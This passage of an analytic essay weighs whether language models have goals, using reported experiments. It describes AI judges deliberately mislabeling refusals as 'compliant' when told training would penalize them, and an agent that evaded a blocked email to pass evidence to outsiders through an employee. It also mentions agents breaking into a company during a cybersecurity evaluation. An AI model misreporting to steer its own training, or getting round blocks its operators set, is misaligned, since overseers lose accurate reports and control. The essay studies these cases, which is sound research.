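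Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies when they asked six models how much a particular person would value flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce a model's answers. This is compatible with the other results, because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences and giving numbers rather than choosing between two options. It shows that a model can be consistent on one kind of question and not on another, so we can't describe models as having or lacking consistent preferences in general.

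### Labeling the same transcripts under different consequences

The experiment that influenced the Changing Lanes reviewer tested whether a model's behavior depends on the consequences it expects. It kept the task and the correct answer the same and changed only what the prompt said would happen afterward. If a system is just doing the task, its answers shouldn't change.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which another AI model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Ten of the instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and eight involved mass surveillance. Each judge had to say whether the other model had complied with its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", because the model had refused. The researchers called each judge 90 times under each condition. The table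 shows how often two of the judges wrongly chose "compliant".

| What the prompt said about the labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage behavior labeled "non-compliant" | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Nothing about consequences | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| Training will discourage behavior labeled "compliant" | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The figures of 74% and 3% come from Claude Opus 4.8, which showed the sharpest change, although the review presents them as if they applied to all the models. In the first condition, three other Claude models chose the wrong label 62% to 83% of the time, and four models from other companies did so 1% to 14% of the time. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking the companies by these results, because they chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

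The difference between conditions is too large to be chance, and knowing the condition helps predict which labels will be wrong. For Claude Opus 4.8, recording whether a label was wrong takes about 0.96 bits per call if we know only the overall rate of wrong labels in the first and last conditions, and about 0.52 if we also know which consequence the prompt described. But the reduction is the same whether we say that the judge wants to protect refusals or just that its labels depend on the prompt's sentence about the consequence.

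One rival explanation is that the judges misunderstood the question. Some reasoned that a model that refuses a harmful request is complying with its developer's principles. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" more strictly, the error rate for Claude Mythos Preview in the first condition fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, although it often declined to give either label. The ambiguity therefore mattered, but it can't explain the whole result, because the original question was equally ambiguous in all three conditions. The judges seem to have used the ambiguity more when doing so protected the refusals.

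Another explanation is that the judges avoid whichever label the prompt connects with something bad. They would then choose "compliant" in the first condition and "non-compliant" in the last, whatever the transcript is about. The transcripts can't rule this out because all of them contain ethical refusals. An experimenter could add transcripts in which a model refuses out of laziness. If the judges want to protect ethical refusals, the consequences should have little effect on how they label the lazy refusals, but if they just avoid the penalized label, the consequences should matter as much as before.

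Changing a label's effect without changing how bad it sounds would also help. For example, the prompt could include a statement that a software fault swaps the two labels before training. A judge that acts on expected consequences should then switch its answers, like the mouse that learns to step left when the ice carries it right.

The judges' written reasoning partly supports the idea that consequences matter. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge wrote that the correct label would push future models toward blind obedience. But this reasoning doesn't always show what produced an answer, and the researchers saw only summaries of it. The judges may also have recognized the situation as a test, or played the part of an AI resisting its makers. If they were playing a part, we might attribute the goal to the character rather than the network, although the labels would be wrong either way.

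Another version also let the judges decline to label the transcript. Claude Opus 4.8 still chose the wrong label in 16.7% of calls in the first condition. In the last condition, no Claude judge chose it more than 3.3% of the time. In a longer task, a model interviewed another model before labeling its behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs when that label would protect a refusal, and in none when the consequences were reversed.

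I think the results count against the simplest form of responsive agency, in which a model pursues only the goal in its instructions. These judges had instructions to label accurately, but their errors favored something else. Drexler allows for prompts that trigger patterns from training, though, so he can still explain the errors that way. To show that the judges have a lasting goal, we would need to see them protect refusals in unrelated tasks too, especially when this made the task harder to complete.

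Lynch and colleagues also describe a case that resembles blocking an agent's route. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that managers had published a misleading safety result. It tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then found that it couldn't post in a channel shared with other companies. Finally, it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee, told her which outside routes remained, and drafted a question that she posted. Its instructions did tell it to do the right thing even when that was hard, so the goal may have been assigned. The researchers had searched for failures like this, and one transcript is weak evidence of how often they happen.

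In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face. A reader of the Changing Lanes review considered this a fairly clear case of AI systems wanting something, namely to pass a test. To check that, we would need to know whether the agents would still have broken in if doing so couldn't have affected their results.

### Where the mechanism predicts better

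*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in memory of Dennett, argues that describing language models by their beliefs and goals is the best way to explain what they do. It notes that knowing about a model's layers and graphics chips hardly helps someone write a prompt. A reader replied that knowing a system "wants" something does little to predict its behavior. We expect different things from a thermostat that wants a warm room and a person who wants one because we know many other things about each. We would have to learn similar details about language models too.

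Knowing the mechanism helps with many specific predictions. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, often several letters long, which helps explain why some of them miscount the letters in a word. If we knew only that a model had the goal of answering correctly, we wouldn't expect it to have trouble with such an easy question.

The experiments above contain other examples. Claude Opus 4.8 at first seemed to mislabel only 50% of transcripts in the condition where it later mislabeled 74.4%. Its reasoning had often reached the length limit before it gave a label, and the rate rose when the researchers raised the limit from about 10,000 tokens to 32,000. In the block experiments, weaker models sometimes kept measuring the same block because they were stuck repeating themselves. An observer who counted measurements as a sign of effort would have mistaken this fault for determination.

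The grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B come closest to directly comparing the two kinds of prediction. The researchers watched the model's moves and also trained small programs to read information from the activity inside the network. One program reconstructed the grid as the network seemed to represent it, and another tried to read off the moves the network was about to make.

| How to predict the model's move | Share of moves predicted |
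|---|---|
| It takes a shortest path on the real grid | 87%, averaged over five grid sizes |
| It takes a shortest path on the grid decoded from the network | 82.5% |
| Read the first move from the network before it reasons | 41.5% |
| Read the first move from the network after it reasons | 66.5% |

The simplest description by goals scored highest, and it needed no access to the network. But the comparison wasn't fair. When two moves were equally good, either one counted as correct for the shortest-path predictions, while the programs that read the network had to name the exact move. The experiments were also designed to find out what the network represents, not to compare methods of prediction.

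The decoded grid was most useful when the model made mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Using the decoded grid is similar to predicting the blindfold chess player's move from where she thinks the rook is, except that the researchers looked for the mistaken belief inside the system. The second row of the table therefore combines the two kinds of description, because the beliefs come from the mechanism but predicting a move from them still requires the goal.

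However, changing a single layer's activity at the points where the researchers had read these representations didn't reliably change the model's moves. The decoded grid may carry information about a belief without being what the network uses to choose its moves.

As with the chess program, anyone who has the network can predict much better by running a copy. Given the same text, the copy produces the exact probability of each possible next token. In the grid experiments, once the model had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1. A description of the model's goals is unlikely to predict a single reply better than running a copy does.

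Running a copy is less useful for predicting an agent that will work for days. To predict the bicycle seller's tenth message, we would need to know what the buyers will have written by then, which we can't learn from the network. We can still predict from the owner's instructions that the agent will turn down any offer below $200. To find out how far such predictions extend, researchers could use a goal-based method and a mechanistic one to assign probabilities to the same actions before an agent starts work, then compare the accuracy of the two forecasts in situations new to both methods.
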